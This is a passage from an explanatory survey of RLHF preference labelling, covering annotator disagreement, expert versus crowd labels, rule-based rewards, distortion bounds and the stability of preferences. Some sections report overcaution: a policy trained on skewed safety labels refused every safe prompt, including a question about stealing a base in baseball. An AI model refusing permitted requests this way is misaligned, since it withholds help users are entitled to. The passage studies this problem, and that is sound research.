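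Much of this would have happened even if the experts had been ordinary crowdworkers. Suppose all four annotators came from the same population, and on every comparison two-thirds of people preferred one answer, a fifth saw a tie and the rest preferred the other answer. Two people would then agree 50% of the time, as the experts did. When the two members of each group agreed with each other, the groups would choose opposite winners 6% of the time and give different labels, counting ties, 21% of the time. On this rough model, the difference between experts and crowdworkers accounts for only about three points of each of Jha's figures. Randomly reassigning each comparison's four labels to the two groups would give a better estimate, because it doesn't assume how opinion is divided.

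### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six models by win rate and got the same order with the experts' labels as with the crowdworkers'. A win rate averages thousands of comparisons, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. If the groups name opposite winners in 90 of a model's 1,000 comparisons, and the model gains 50 wins and loses 40 when the labels are switched, its win rate rises by only one point. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points.

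Two neighbouring models swap places when the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the closest two models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha estimates that changing the annotators would have a 28% chance of altering a ranking of six models, an 86% chance for ten models and an over 99% chance for twenty.

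These estimates assume evenly spaced models, which would put the six models 4 points apart. The same calculation with their actual gaps (11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points) gives about 60% instead of 28%. Resampling the comparisons also gave 28%, but that procedure starts from the changes that happened to occur in MultiPref. Luck was therefore a considerable part of why the ranking did not change, and a ten-model ranking would probably have changed.

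Averaging probably protects a reward model less than it protects a win rate. Training combines evidence from many pairs, so reward models tolerate randomly flipped labels. But a reward model also learns what people like in each subject, and a difference between the groups on one subject doesn't cancel an opposite difference on another. Suppose experts prefer shorter maths answers and longer travel advice, while crowdworkers prefer the opposite. A language model's win rate could be the same with both groups, yet reward models trained on the two sets of labels would disagree about both subjects. This is a conjecture, because Jha did not train reward models on the two groups' labels.

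Jha tested three open-weight models as judges on 2,500 of the comparisons, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. On comparisons where the order didn't affect their choice, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. This may be because developers had trained the models on crowdworkers' labels, but Jha had no information about their training data. The order of the answers mattered more than which group the judges were compared with, since swapping the answers reversed the judges' preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons.

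### Recognising a disputed pair

Zhang and colleagues counted 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's as disputed, leaving out pairs with only slight preferences or ties. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The causes of disagreement depend partly on the prompts. Differences in how the two responses refused a request contributed to 20% of MultiPref's disputed pairs but none of HelpSteer2's, and MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Taste in writing contributed to 14% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. For example, one user asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and a guideline is unlikely to settle which of two such recipes is better.

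An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent disagreement about an answer. Zhang and colleagues trained one that predicts an average score and a spread for each answer. The difference between two answers' scores therefore also has a spread, which the model uses to calculate the probability of each label. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. When the spread is wide, the model can predict that many people will strongly prefer A and many others will strongly prefer B.

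On MultiPref, this model predicted individual preferences about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%), but it was better at recognising strongly disputed pairs. Given one such pair and one other pair, it rated the disputed one as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model, which is slightly worse than guessing. The higher rate is still too low to rely on for any single pair.

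AI judges have the same weakness. One judge named a winner about as often on disputed MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as on pairs where people agreed (73.1%). Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 of the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge. On 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. A developer whose model refuses such requests by design would lose points for a policy that many users might support.

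### Sending the difficult comparisons to people

If AI judges handle easy pairs well, a project can save its human labels for the rest. Miranda and colleagues used MultiPref to study how to route comparisons between people and AI. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a similar approach on Anthropic's HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summaries:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
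2. The method sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's label. When the reward model strongly favours the other answer, the method flips the label without asking anyone.
3. People label the next most doubtful pairs. The method keeps the AI labels that the reward model supports most clearly and leaves out some of the uncertain ones.
4. A new reward model trains on this mixture, with the human labels repeated to give them more weight. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

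Xu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on each set of labels and measured their win rates against the starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% replaced by human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Routing, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All from people | 55.7% | 60.2% |

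Routing beat human labels alone by about two points and AI labels alone by nine and three points. Routing and random replacement used the same number of human labels, so the comparison between them shows that it matters which pairs people label.

It is less clear that routing is better than labelling everything by hand. The all-human policies were trained on people's original labels, but the routed labels came from a reward model, which can average out annotators' mistakes. Relabelling the all-human dataset with its own reward model might have produced the same gain. The experiment also took its human labels from existing datasets instead of hiring annotators. Its reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on HH-RLHF, where others typically get around 70%, so its version of the data was presumably much cleaner than the original.

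Routing also treats the human label as the correct one. The pairs it sends to people are likely to be those people disagree on, so the label may depend on who receives the pair. As with DeepMind's informative pairs, one label per pair may not be enough.

### Does expertise raise agreement or change the verdict?

Professionals judging work in their own field don't agree much more often than OpenAI's contractors did. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or building a spreadsheet. People from the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison of the finished work. They agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

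The 70.8% was scored more leniently than OpenAI's 72.6% for InstructGPT, because two graders get half credit when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two people guessing with equal odds among the three options would score 56%. As in OpenAI's summarization project, agreement was higher when the responses differed more in quality, which here happened when weaker models wrote them.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports similar agreement between experts and AI judges. The AI judges agreed with dietitians on 68% of comparisons and with clinical psychologists on 64%.

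Physicians agreed less often in *MedSonor* (2026), which tested AI models that work with clinical audio. Six physicians judged the same 18 comparisons and gave the same label 59.6% of the time, counting ties as a separate label. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from 46% to 74%. The two attending (senior) physicians agreed on 52.9% and the residents on 59.8%, but the attendings' figure is based on at most 18 comparisons, so the difference is weak evidence that seniority affects agreement.

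These studies had no non-experts judging the same work, so they can't show whether expertise raised agreement. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides that comparison for fiction and literary non-fiction. Trained writers and AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The readers were 28 people from creative-writing master's programmes and 516 college-educated members of the public. They saw one human and one AI passage at a time, without knowing which was which.

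| Judgements of writing quality | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI passage, model given instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| Kappa for those judgements | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Chose the AI passage, model fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Kappa for those judgements | 0.67 | 0.12 |

(The percentages follow from the study's odds ratios.)

Here expertise raised agreement and also changed which passages readers preferred. Trained readers clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models, while general readers preferred the AI's. Reward models trained on the two groups' labels would therefore have pushed the writing in opposite directions. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés explained part of the trained readers' dislike of the AI passages, and fine-tuning removed many of those clichés. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (January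 2026) also compared the two kinds of reader, and reported that the gap between them on writing quality shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7 after fine-tuning.

The general readers agreed with each other very little (a kappa of only 0.08), but their preference for the AI passages was statistically clear across thousands of judgements. The trained readers agreed more, perhaps because they noticed real faults that others missed, or because their programmes had taught them the same conventions. The trained readers had also written the human passages, although none of them judged their own.

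Shared training in the task seems to matter more for agreement than general education does. In MultiPref, where expertise largely meant having a degree, the experts agreed with each other only half the time. Whether a developer should prefer the experts' labels depends on their purpose. A dietitian can recognise dangerous advice that a patient would miss, but general readers are better judges of what they enjoy.

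### What one reward model learns from a divided population

Annotators within any group will want different things, but ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to all their labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the preferences of a "mythical" user who may not resemble anyone in the population. They asked how satisfied real people would be, on average, with a policy trained for that user.

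In their model, each person i gets satisfaction uᵢ, between 0 and 1, from each answer and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

P(person i prefers A to B) = σ(k · (uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)))

The constant k determines how reliably choices follow satisfaction. If k is 1, someone who gets full satisfaction from A and none from B picks B 27% of the time. If k is 10, they almost never pick B.

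Suppose k = 10, and 30% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from answer A and 0 from B, while the other 70% get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The first group almost always chooses A. The second group still chooses A 27% of the time because they barely care. A therefore gets 49% of the labels and B gets 51%, so a reward model with enough data scores B slightly higher and best-of-N picks B every time, even though average satisfaction is 0.30 with A and only 0.07 with B.

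More labels of the same kind would only make the reward model more confident in its choice. The labels record which answer each person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Noise in people's choices helps reveal this, because someone with a slight preference picks the other answer more often than someone with a strong one, but that difference disappears as k rises.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the best achievable average satisfaction divided by what the trained policy achieves. In the example it is 0.30/0.07, or 4.3. They prove that if each person gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

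(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number.

With such a limit, it can be far worse. Suppose that nearly everyone loves answer C, gets a little satisfaction (0.1) from A and gets nothing from B, while 2 people in 10,000 love B and get nothing from the others. Almost all the labels compare A or B with C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because those few people love it, so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model hardly ever writes C, the limit prevents the policy from learning to write it often, and the policy chooses B over A. For k = 10, average satisfaction with A is 500 times higher than with B.

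Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the limit would beat on average, instead of giving each answer a score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the lower bound above, so no method can offer a better guarantee. It would still choose B in the 30/70 example, because the labels there don't contain the information needed to do better.

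Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, replied in 2026 with a more favourable analysis of RLHF. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They argue that the extreme losses come from a mismatch between the answers people compared and those the starting model writes. For RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards, they show that in a representative case distortion grows roughly in proportion to

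k · B

where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the preference data and its frequency in the starting model's output. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3. In the example with C, the ratio is in the thousands. When the two distributions match, RLHF's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible.

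This adds a reason to collect labels on a policy's own answers, as Anthropic and Meta did. Reusing a public dataset of other models' answers creates the mismatch that Oko and colleagues warn about, though the loss should be moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. All these bounds are for worst cases, and the loss in real populations may be much smaller.

Even the best single policy has to compromise, but a chatbot that knows something about its users can treat them differently. In the 30/70 example, giving A to the enthusiasts and B to everyone else raises average satisfaction to 0.37. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that may overlap, still with one label per person. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated choice per person and measuring satisfaction with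 held-out ratings. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone received the same policy.

The number of labels needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population, so halving that share doubles the total number of labels. Group membership must also predict what people want. Xu and Jurgens report that, outside socially charged subjects such as hate speech, demographic attributes often fail to explain how people label texts. When people disagree about verbosity, a user's request for short answers is likely to be more informative than age or nationality.

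## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: written guidelines and safety labels

Annotators sometimes disagree because their tastes differ, and guidelines can't make people who like short answers agree with people who like long ones. They also disagree, or agree on the wrong thing, because nobody has told them what the developer wants. OpenAI had this second problem when it collected labels on how a chatbot should respond to dangerous requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes what went wrong and a method that replaces most of those labels with written rules and a language model that checks whether responses follow them.

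### What the guidelines left out

In one experiment, annotators ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. An annotator can make this choice carefully and in good faith, and if other annotators make it too, agreement will be high.

A worse problem arose with annotators who had labelled similar prompts for months and had detailed scoring instructions. They generated four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. If the request called for a refusal, a short, polite one scored 7, a long-winded one scored lower, and an answer with forbidden content scored 1. The instructions asked for varied answers but didn't say how often the four answers to a safe prompt should include a needless refusal. Only about a third of the safe prompts had one.

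Safe prompts and prompts that called for a refusal were equally common, and each of the latter came with an ideal refusal. The reward model's safety data therefore contained about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, the policy trained on it refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. Measuring annotator agreement would not have revealed the problem, because it lay in which answers were compared, and every rating may have been correct. The researchers fixed the data by replacing one weaker answer to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. Anthropic's red-teaming data had a similar gap, with few good answers to harmful requests.

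Labels also go out of date when the guidelines change. Suppose the guidelines first favour refusals that explain the relevant law, and later ask for a one-sentence apology. Annotators who followed the first version marked the longer refusal as better, which is wrong under the second. Careful annotators all made the same choice, so the error is systematic. Mu and colleagues trained one policy on outdated safety labels, and none of its refusals had the style the current rules asked for. When they added the rule-based reward, 75.2% of refusals did, and needless refusals fell by about ten percentage points.

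### From a written policy to a reward

The method starts from the same document that annotators would need, a policy stating which requests are unsafe and how the chatbot should respond to each kind. There are three types of response. The chatbot can comply, give a "hard refusal" (a brief apology and a statement that it can't help), or give a "soft refusal", which acknowledges a distressed user's feelings but declines to describe methods of self-harm. Mu and colleagues then proceed as follows:

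1. They split the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language".
2. For each type of response, they write rules about which statements should be true. A soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, while a hard refusal should leave this out. A soft refusal should also avoid listing specific resources, which rules out the US hotline number.
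3. A language model grades each statement, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a score between 0 and 1. To check the grader, the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and rewrote its prompts until it made few mistakes.
4. They give each score a weight. The comparisons for this step come from a language model, which writes four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. If the request calls for a refusal, one answer is an ideal refusal, two are flawed refusals and one contains the forbidden content. The rules determine how the four rank.
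5. During reinforcement learning, they add the weighted scores to the reward from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

Write φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the scores and w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights. The total is

total reward = r(answer) + w₁ · φ₁ + w₂ · φ₂ + …

and for each pair of answers that the rules rank, the weights are chosen to reduce

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

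For example, a helpfulness reward model might give bomb-making instructions a score of 2 and a refusal 0.5. Without the rules, the loss is 2.5, and it reaches zero only when the rules add at least 2.5 more points to the refusal's score than to the instructions' score. Each type of response has at most 23 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes.

The 518 human labels served only to tune the grader. Much more human judgement went into the rules. The method also depends on a capable grader: the largest model tested judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, while the smallest managed 43.8%, which is worse than guessing. The largest was better at spotting threats (99.6%) than at telling whether an answer fully met the request (82.9%).

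### Results against human safety labels

Members of the research team judged three policies without knowing which was which. The last column is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the other two columns, 2ab/(a + b).

| Training data or reward for safety | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness labels only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
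| Human safety labels, after the repair | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The policy trained on human safety labels had a lower F1 score than the one with no safety training. It refused to answer a question about stealing a base in baseball, and F1 counts that as heavily as a dangerous answer. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, two automatic classifiers flagged the rule-trained policy's answers about four times as often as those of the policy trained on human labels (4.1% against 1.0%, and 4.8% against 1.2%). A developer who worried mainly about harmful answers could reasonably have chosen the human labels.

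The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules down. The model trained with rule-based rewards also had better-balanced training examples, and its rules entered the reward directly rather than through a reward model. Because the judges knew OpenAI's policy very well, their ratings measure how closely each model followed that policy, not whether the policy is good.

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4. It also acknowledges that rules are hard to write for subjective tasks such as judging an essay, and that handing safety checks to a model reduces human oversight and may amplify the model's biases.

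### Sparrow: asking about one rule at a time

DeepMind had split its requirements into rules two years earlier, but it used people to judge whether the chatbot broke them. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a chatbot with 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". An annotator saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then recorded whether it had. The team collected 14,576 of these conversations.

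They also ran one of the few direct tests of whether a more specific question raises agreement. Annotators judged the same 1,078 conversations against each specific rule and against a general rule about harmful statements, with two people answering each question independently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 for whether it had broken the general one. The 95% intervals (0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46) don't overlap. However, the first figure merges the answers to many questions into one verdict, which may itself have affected agreement. Some specific rules also didn't help, because annotators agreed poorly about subtle ones, such as the ban on microaggressions.

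Specific rules also made the labels easier to learn from. A classifier given the rule along with the conversation ranked a violation above a harmless conversation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for one trained only to recognise unsafe conversations. With half the data, the first classifier still reached 81%. The two classifiers also had different designs, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

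When judging overall quality, Sparrow's annotators had no such rules and picked the best of three answers. They agreed 67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.44, even though they had all completed a tutorial and passed comprehension checks. Many had never done the rule task, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that they sometimes preferred an answer without realising that it broke a rule.

### When the principles don't settle the case

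Rules decide a comparison only if they point the same way. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, borrow a term from law, where judges have discretion when the law leaves a case open. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from a project that gathers principles from the public. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one better followed each principle, or neither. The pairs came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. Each pair falls into one of three classes:

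- Consensus: at least one principle favours one answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: different principles favour different answers. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" refers the user to an expert.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

Between 15% and 20% of pairs were conflicts. On the consensus pairs, 28.9% of the human labels in Anthropic's data contradicted the principles. The corresponding rates in PKU-SafeRLHF were 14.4% for general labels, 14.0% for safety labels and 20.0% for helpfulness labels.

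Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness, which is too strong a word. The annotators had never seen these principles, and Anthropic had mostly let its crowdworkers follow their own intuitions. A "consensus" may rest on a single principle when the other twenty favour neither response, and GPT-4o also had to use discretion to apply the principles. The 28.9% is close to the 25% of labels that Yeh and colleagues reversed when they relabelled some of Anthropic's data. Ordinary mistakes and close calls could account for much of the 28.9%.

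When two principles conflicted, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the human label matched each one, then used a logistic formula like Bradley-Terry's to turn the counts into a ranking. Anthropic's crowdworkers gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness, obedience or free speech, though no principle prevailed in every conflict. This ranking emerged from thousands of separate choices rather than from anyone's decision about priorities.

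Two reward models trained on the labels learned the order of the principles fairly well, reversing 14% and 21% of the pairs. The policies trained with those reward models reversed 71% and 44%, and were no closer to the crowdworkers than before training. These results are weaker evidence of a serious failure of RLHF than they appear, because the researchers asked each policy to judge pairs of answers and did not examine what it wrote. One policy went against the consensus in two-thirds of cases, which suggests that it was simply bad at judging answers.

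More rules won't remove discretion. According to Buyl and colleagues, adding principles leaves fewer pairs undecided but probably creates more conflicts, while making principles narrower reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs undecided. OpenAI's policy avoids many conflicts by fixing the type of response for each kind of request, so its writers make the choice in advance. Someone still has to decide what kind of request each prompt is. OpenAI's annotators agreed with its automatic labels on 85% of the prompts labeled safe to answer, 90% of those labeled for a hard refusal and 96% of those labeled for a soft refusal.

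### Do instructions and interfaces change agreement?

Few experiments have changed the instructions or the interface while keeping the items fixed. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tried a new interface on six trained annotators at Google, who had helped design it. When an annotator selected a word, the new interface highlighted it throughout the article and the summaries. Average kappa was 0.59 on 500 documents with the old interface and 0.46 on another 500 with the new one.

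The new screen may not have caused the drop in kappa. The annotators had used the old screen for six months, and had used it to pick the best of five summaries. On the new screen they ranked as many good summaries as they liked, for different documents. Kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop. All six annotators, including one who had never used the highlighting, called it useful.

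More recent studies have varied the format of the question:

- *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) had three groups label the same 1,000 examples from each dataset. Agreement was on average 17.9% higher with the paper's own format, based on a branch of logic that allows for hesitation, than with a plain choice between two answers. Each format had its own five annotators, so the gap may partly reflect who was in each group.
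- *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared direct choices with ratings on the same 612 pairs of images. The share of pairs on which at least four of five experts agreed was 65.6% in one format and 52.7% in the other.
- In a project on anti-autistic speech, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) found that comparing two sentences took twice as long as rating them on a scale and gave the lowest agreement. A yes-or-no scale gave the highest. Agreement also rose from worse than chance to moderate as the team revised its labelling scheme.

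The format matters, but none of these studies tested different guidelines with the same annotators on the same pairs of ordinary chatbot answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) showed that training and interfaces can also change which sequence of actions people choose, even when the underlying rewards stay the same.

### Better judgement or a shared rule

Suppose each annotator picks the better answer 84% of the time, so that two of them agree on 73% of pairs. If they get a search engine and their accuracy rises to 92%, agreement rises to 85%. Suppose instead that the guidelines tell everyone to pick the shorter answer, which is better in 70% of pairs. Agreement rises to 100%, but the share of correct labels falls from 84% to 70%. A majority vote would have corrected many of the original mistakes, but it corrects none of the new ones because every annotator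 makes the same mistakes.

A rise in agreement therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the guidelines, such as questions with known answers or the opinion of people who haven't read them. OpenAI's summarization researchers reported no such check for their 95% agreement after discussion. Careful judgement may also play a role in agreement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements and found higher agreement where people had re-read parts of the text. Agreement was lower where reading times were long, presumably because hard pairs take longer, so the study can't show that making people re-read would help.

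Sparrow's general harm rule left annotators free to look for any harm. They found harms that no specific rule covered in at least 19 conversations, about 3% of those they produced. People who judged these conversations only by the specific rules could all have agreed that nothing was wrong. Kraus and Kroll advise against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, because rigid rules can keep annotators from using their ordinary understanding.

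Adding a new annotator can also show how much of a team's agreement comes from habit. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones in the third round, and exact agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, and the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have been oversensitive, or the others may have learned to overlook milder cases. The team resolved the disagreements through discussion and revised its guidelines, which would tend to raise agreement whichever explanation is right.

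## Swapped choices and inconsistent answers: do annotators hold the preferences they report?

Guidelines can get annotators to agree with one another, but this doesn't show whether each annotator has a settled preference. In March 2026, Wu tested for settled preferences by swapping people's choices after they had made them.

### Most people didn't notice the swap

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and had each pick the better reply in 20 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After half of these choices, Wu showed the participant a single reply on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them why. Four of these ten replies were ones the participant had rejected. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the other reply, so participants could check only from memory whether they had chosen the one shown.

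The annotators pointed out the swap on 18 of 200 trials, or 9%. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps.

In one of Wu's pairs, both replies explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the reply that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet outshone only by the sun and moon. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate, citing its claim about brightness.

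| What the participant wrote after a swap | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the reply they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the reply they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Gave vague praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants therefore remembered more than the 91% of swaps that went unmentioned would suggest. In 69 cases they still gave reasons for their real choice, and they clearly defended the reply they had rejected in only 42. These counts are approximate, because language models sorted the comments and a second round of checks moved 13 to another category. Some people may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, since nine who never objected during the task described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

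### What this means for the labels

Wu treats the result as evidence that many RLHF labels are unstable, and connects it to the experiments on flipped labels. But participants chose before the swap, and an ordinary campaign would have recorded that original choice. The swap doesn't change how good that choice was, so neither the 91% nor the 21% is an error rate. Someone can compare two replies carefully, pick one for a good reason, and a moment later forget which details belonged to which.

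The experiment does suggest that people's commitment to their choices, or their memory of them, was weak. Justifications for swapped replies were as long as those for replies people had actually chosen, and took as long to write. If a project checks labels by asking annotators to explain them, a plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the label is right. Asking people to review their choices could even change what they prefer. Wu cites earlier work in which people were shown the wrong face as their choice and kept the altered preference in later choices.

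The study was small and covered one task. The 95% interval for unnoticed swaps, 86% to 94%, treats all 200 trials as independent, although the 18 detections came from only 11 people. People may also have cared little which reply they chose in many of the pairs, since both replies in this dataset are often bad.

Wu's participants matched the dataset's original labels on 56.1% of pairs, compared with 63% for Anthropic's researchers. If the participants and the original crowdworkers were equally accurate, each was right about 67% of the time. If the crowdworkers were right 75% of the time, as the 63% figure could imply, Wu's participants were right only 62% of the time. The low match rate may therefore be due to Wu's participants as much as to the original labels. Wu asked only for the better reply, and on red-teaming conversations some participants may have picked the more helpful one where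 Anthropic wanted the safer one.

### How annotators read the answers

De Langis and colleagues used mouse tracking to study how people reach a choice. The screen blurred the text until people moved the mouse over it. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the same dataset. Their choices matched the original labels 59% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators was 0.25, which corresponds to about 63% raw agreement.

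Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they ended up choosing in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%, and 74% of those who re-read anything looked at the chosen answer last. This looks like a final check on a real but not very firm judgement. In 18% of trials annotators went back and forth between the two answers, which was more common among those who disagreed with each other.

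People also skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one, mostly near the end. They may have stopped reading the rejected answer because they had already seen enough, or rejected it partly because they had read less of it. Skipping might also explain some of Wu's unnoticed swaps, since people can't recognise text they haven't read.

Annotators who agreed had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed, so skipping did not appear to reduce agreement. It could still make the labels less accurate if all three annotators skipped a paragraph containing an error. The blurred screen may have made annotators skip more than they normally would, since some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

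### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether preferences are stable by having ten participants judge 75 of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Each pair contained AI answers to a participant's own question, and some of the answers drew on personal details about the participant.

Participants preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs that gap could be due to chance. The other 24 may not all be reversals, because participants could also call the answers about the same.

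If people report their usual preference equally reliably on every pair, a repeat rate of 68% means that they choose against it one time in five. This is surprisingly often, given that the questions were their own and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

The 68% is also lower than the 73% at which OpenAI's contractors agreed with *each other*, which again suggests unsteady judgement, though the tasks were very different. A proper test needs several people to judge the same pairs several times.

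Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran such a test on moral choices. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Three of the repeated pairs were controversial. On the closest, the answers split 53% to 47%, yet each person chose their own usual patient 86% of the time on average. (This measure flatters people a little. Someone tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59%, because it counts whichever patient came up more often.)

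We can estimate from the published averages and spreads that two different people would give the same answer to a controversial pair 50% to 60% of the time, and that one person asked twice would repeat their answer roughly 80% of the time. So people on these pairs mostly disagreed because they held different views. If the researchers had asked each person only once, the 53/47 split would have looked random.

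A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar stability. The 404 people it analysed, who all completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. They were less consistent on pairs with more trade-offs and when they took longer to answer. They may have been unusually conscientious, since about two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions.

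Not every changed answer is a mistake. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time, while others fluctuated without any pattern. A repeat test counts any change as inconsistency, but the later label is presumably better if the annotator thought harder, and may be worse if they were tired.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two AI answers were, which is closer to chatbot preference labelling than judging kidney patients described by a few facts. Agreement between people was modest, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning, but each person's ratings were stable when the same pair came back later in reverse order. The study measured similarity rather than preference, so it is still unclear how much disagreement in ordinary preference labels comes from unsteady judgement and how much from real differences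 between people.

### From no opinion to a settled preference

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, uses inconsistency to judge whether a label reflects a preference at all. It draws on survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The paper distinguishes four kinds of response:

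- **No opinion.** The annotator answers only because the task requires it. One person scored the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.
- **A failure of measurement.** The annotator misreads the text or misunderstands the scale. One person gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that merely repeated the user's question.
- **A preference made up on the spot.** The judgement depends on what comes to mind. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from one person, who may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
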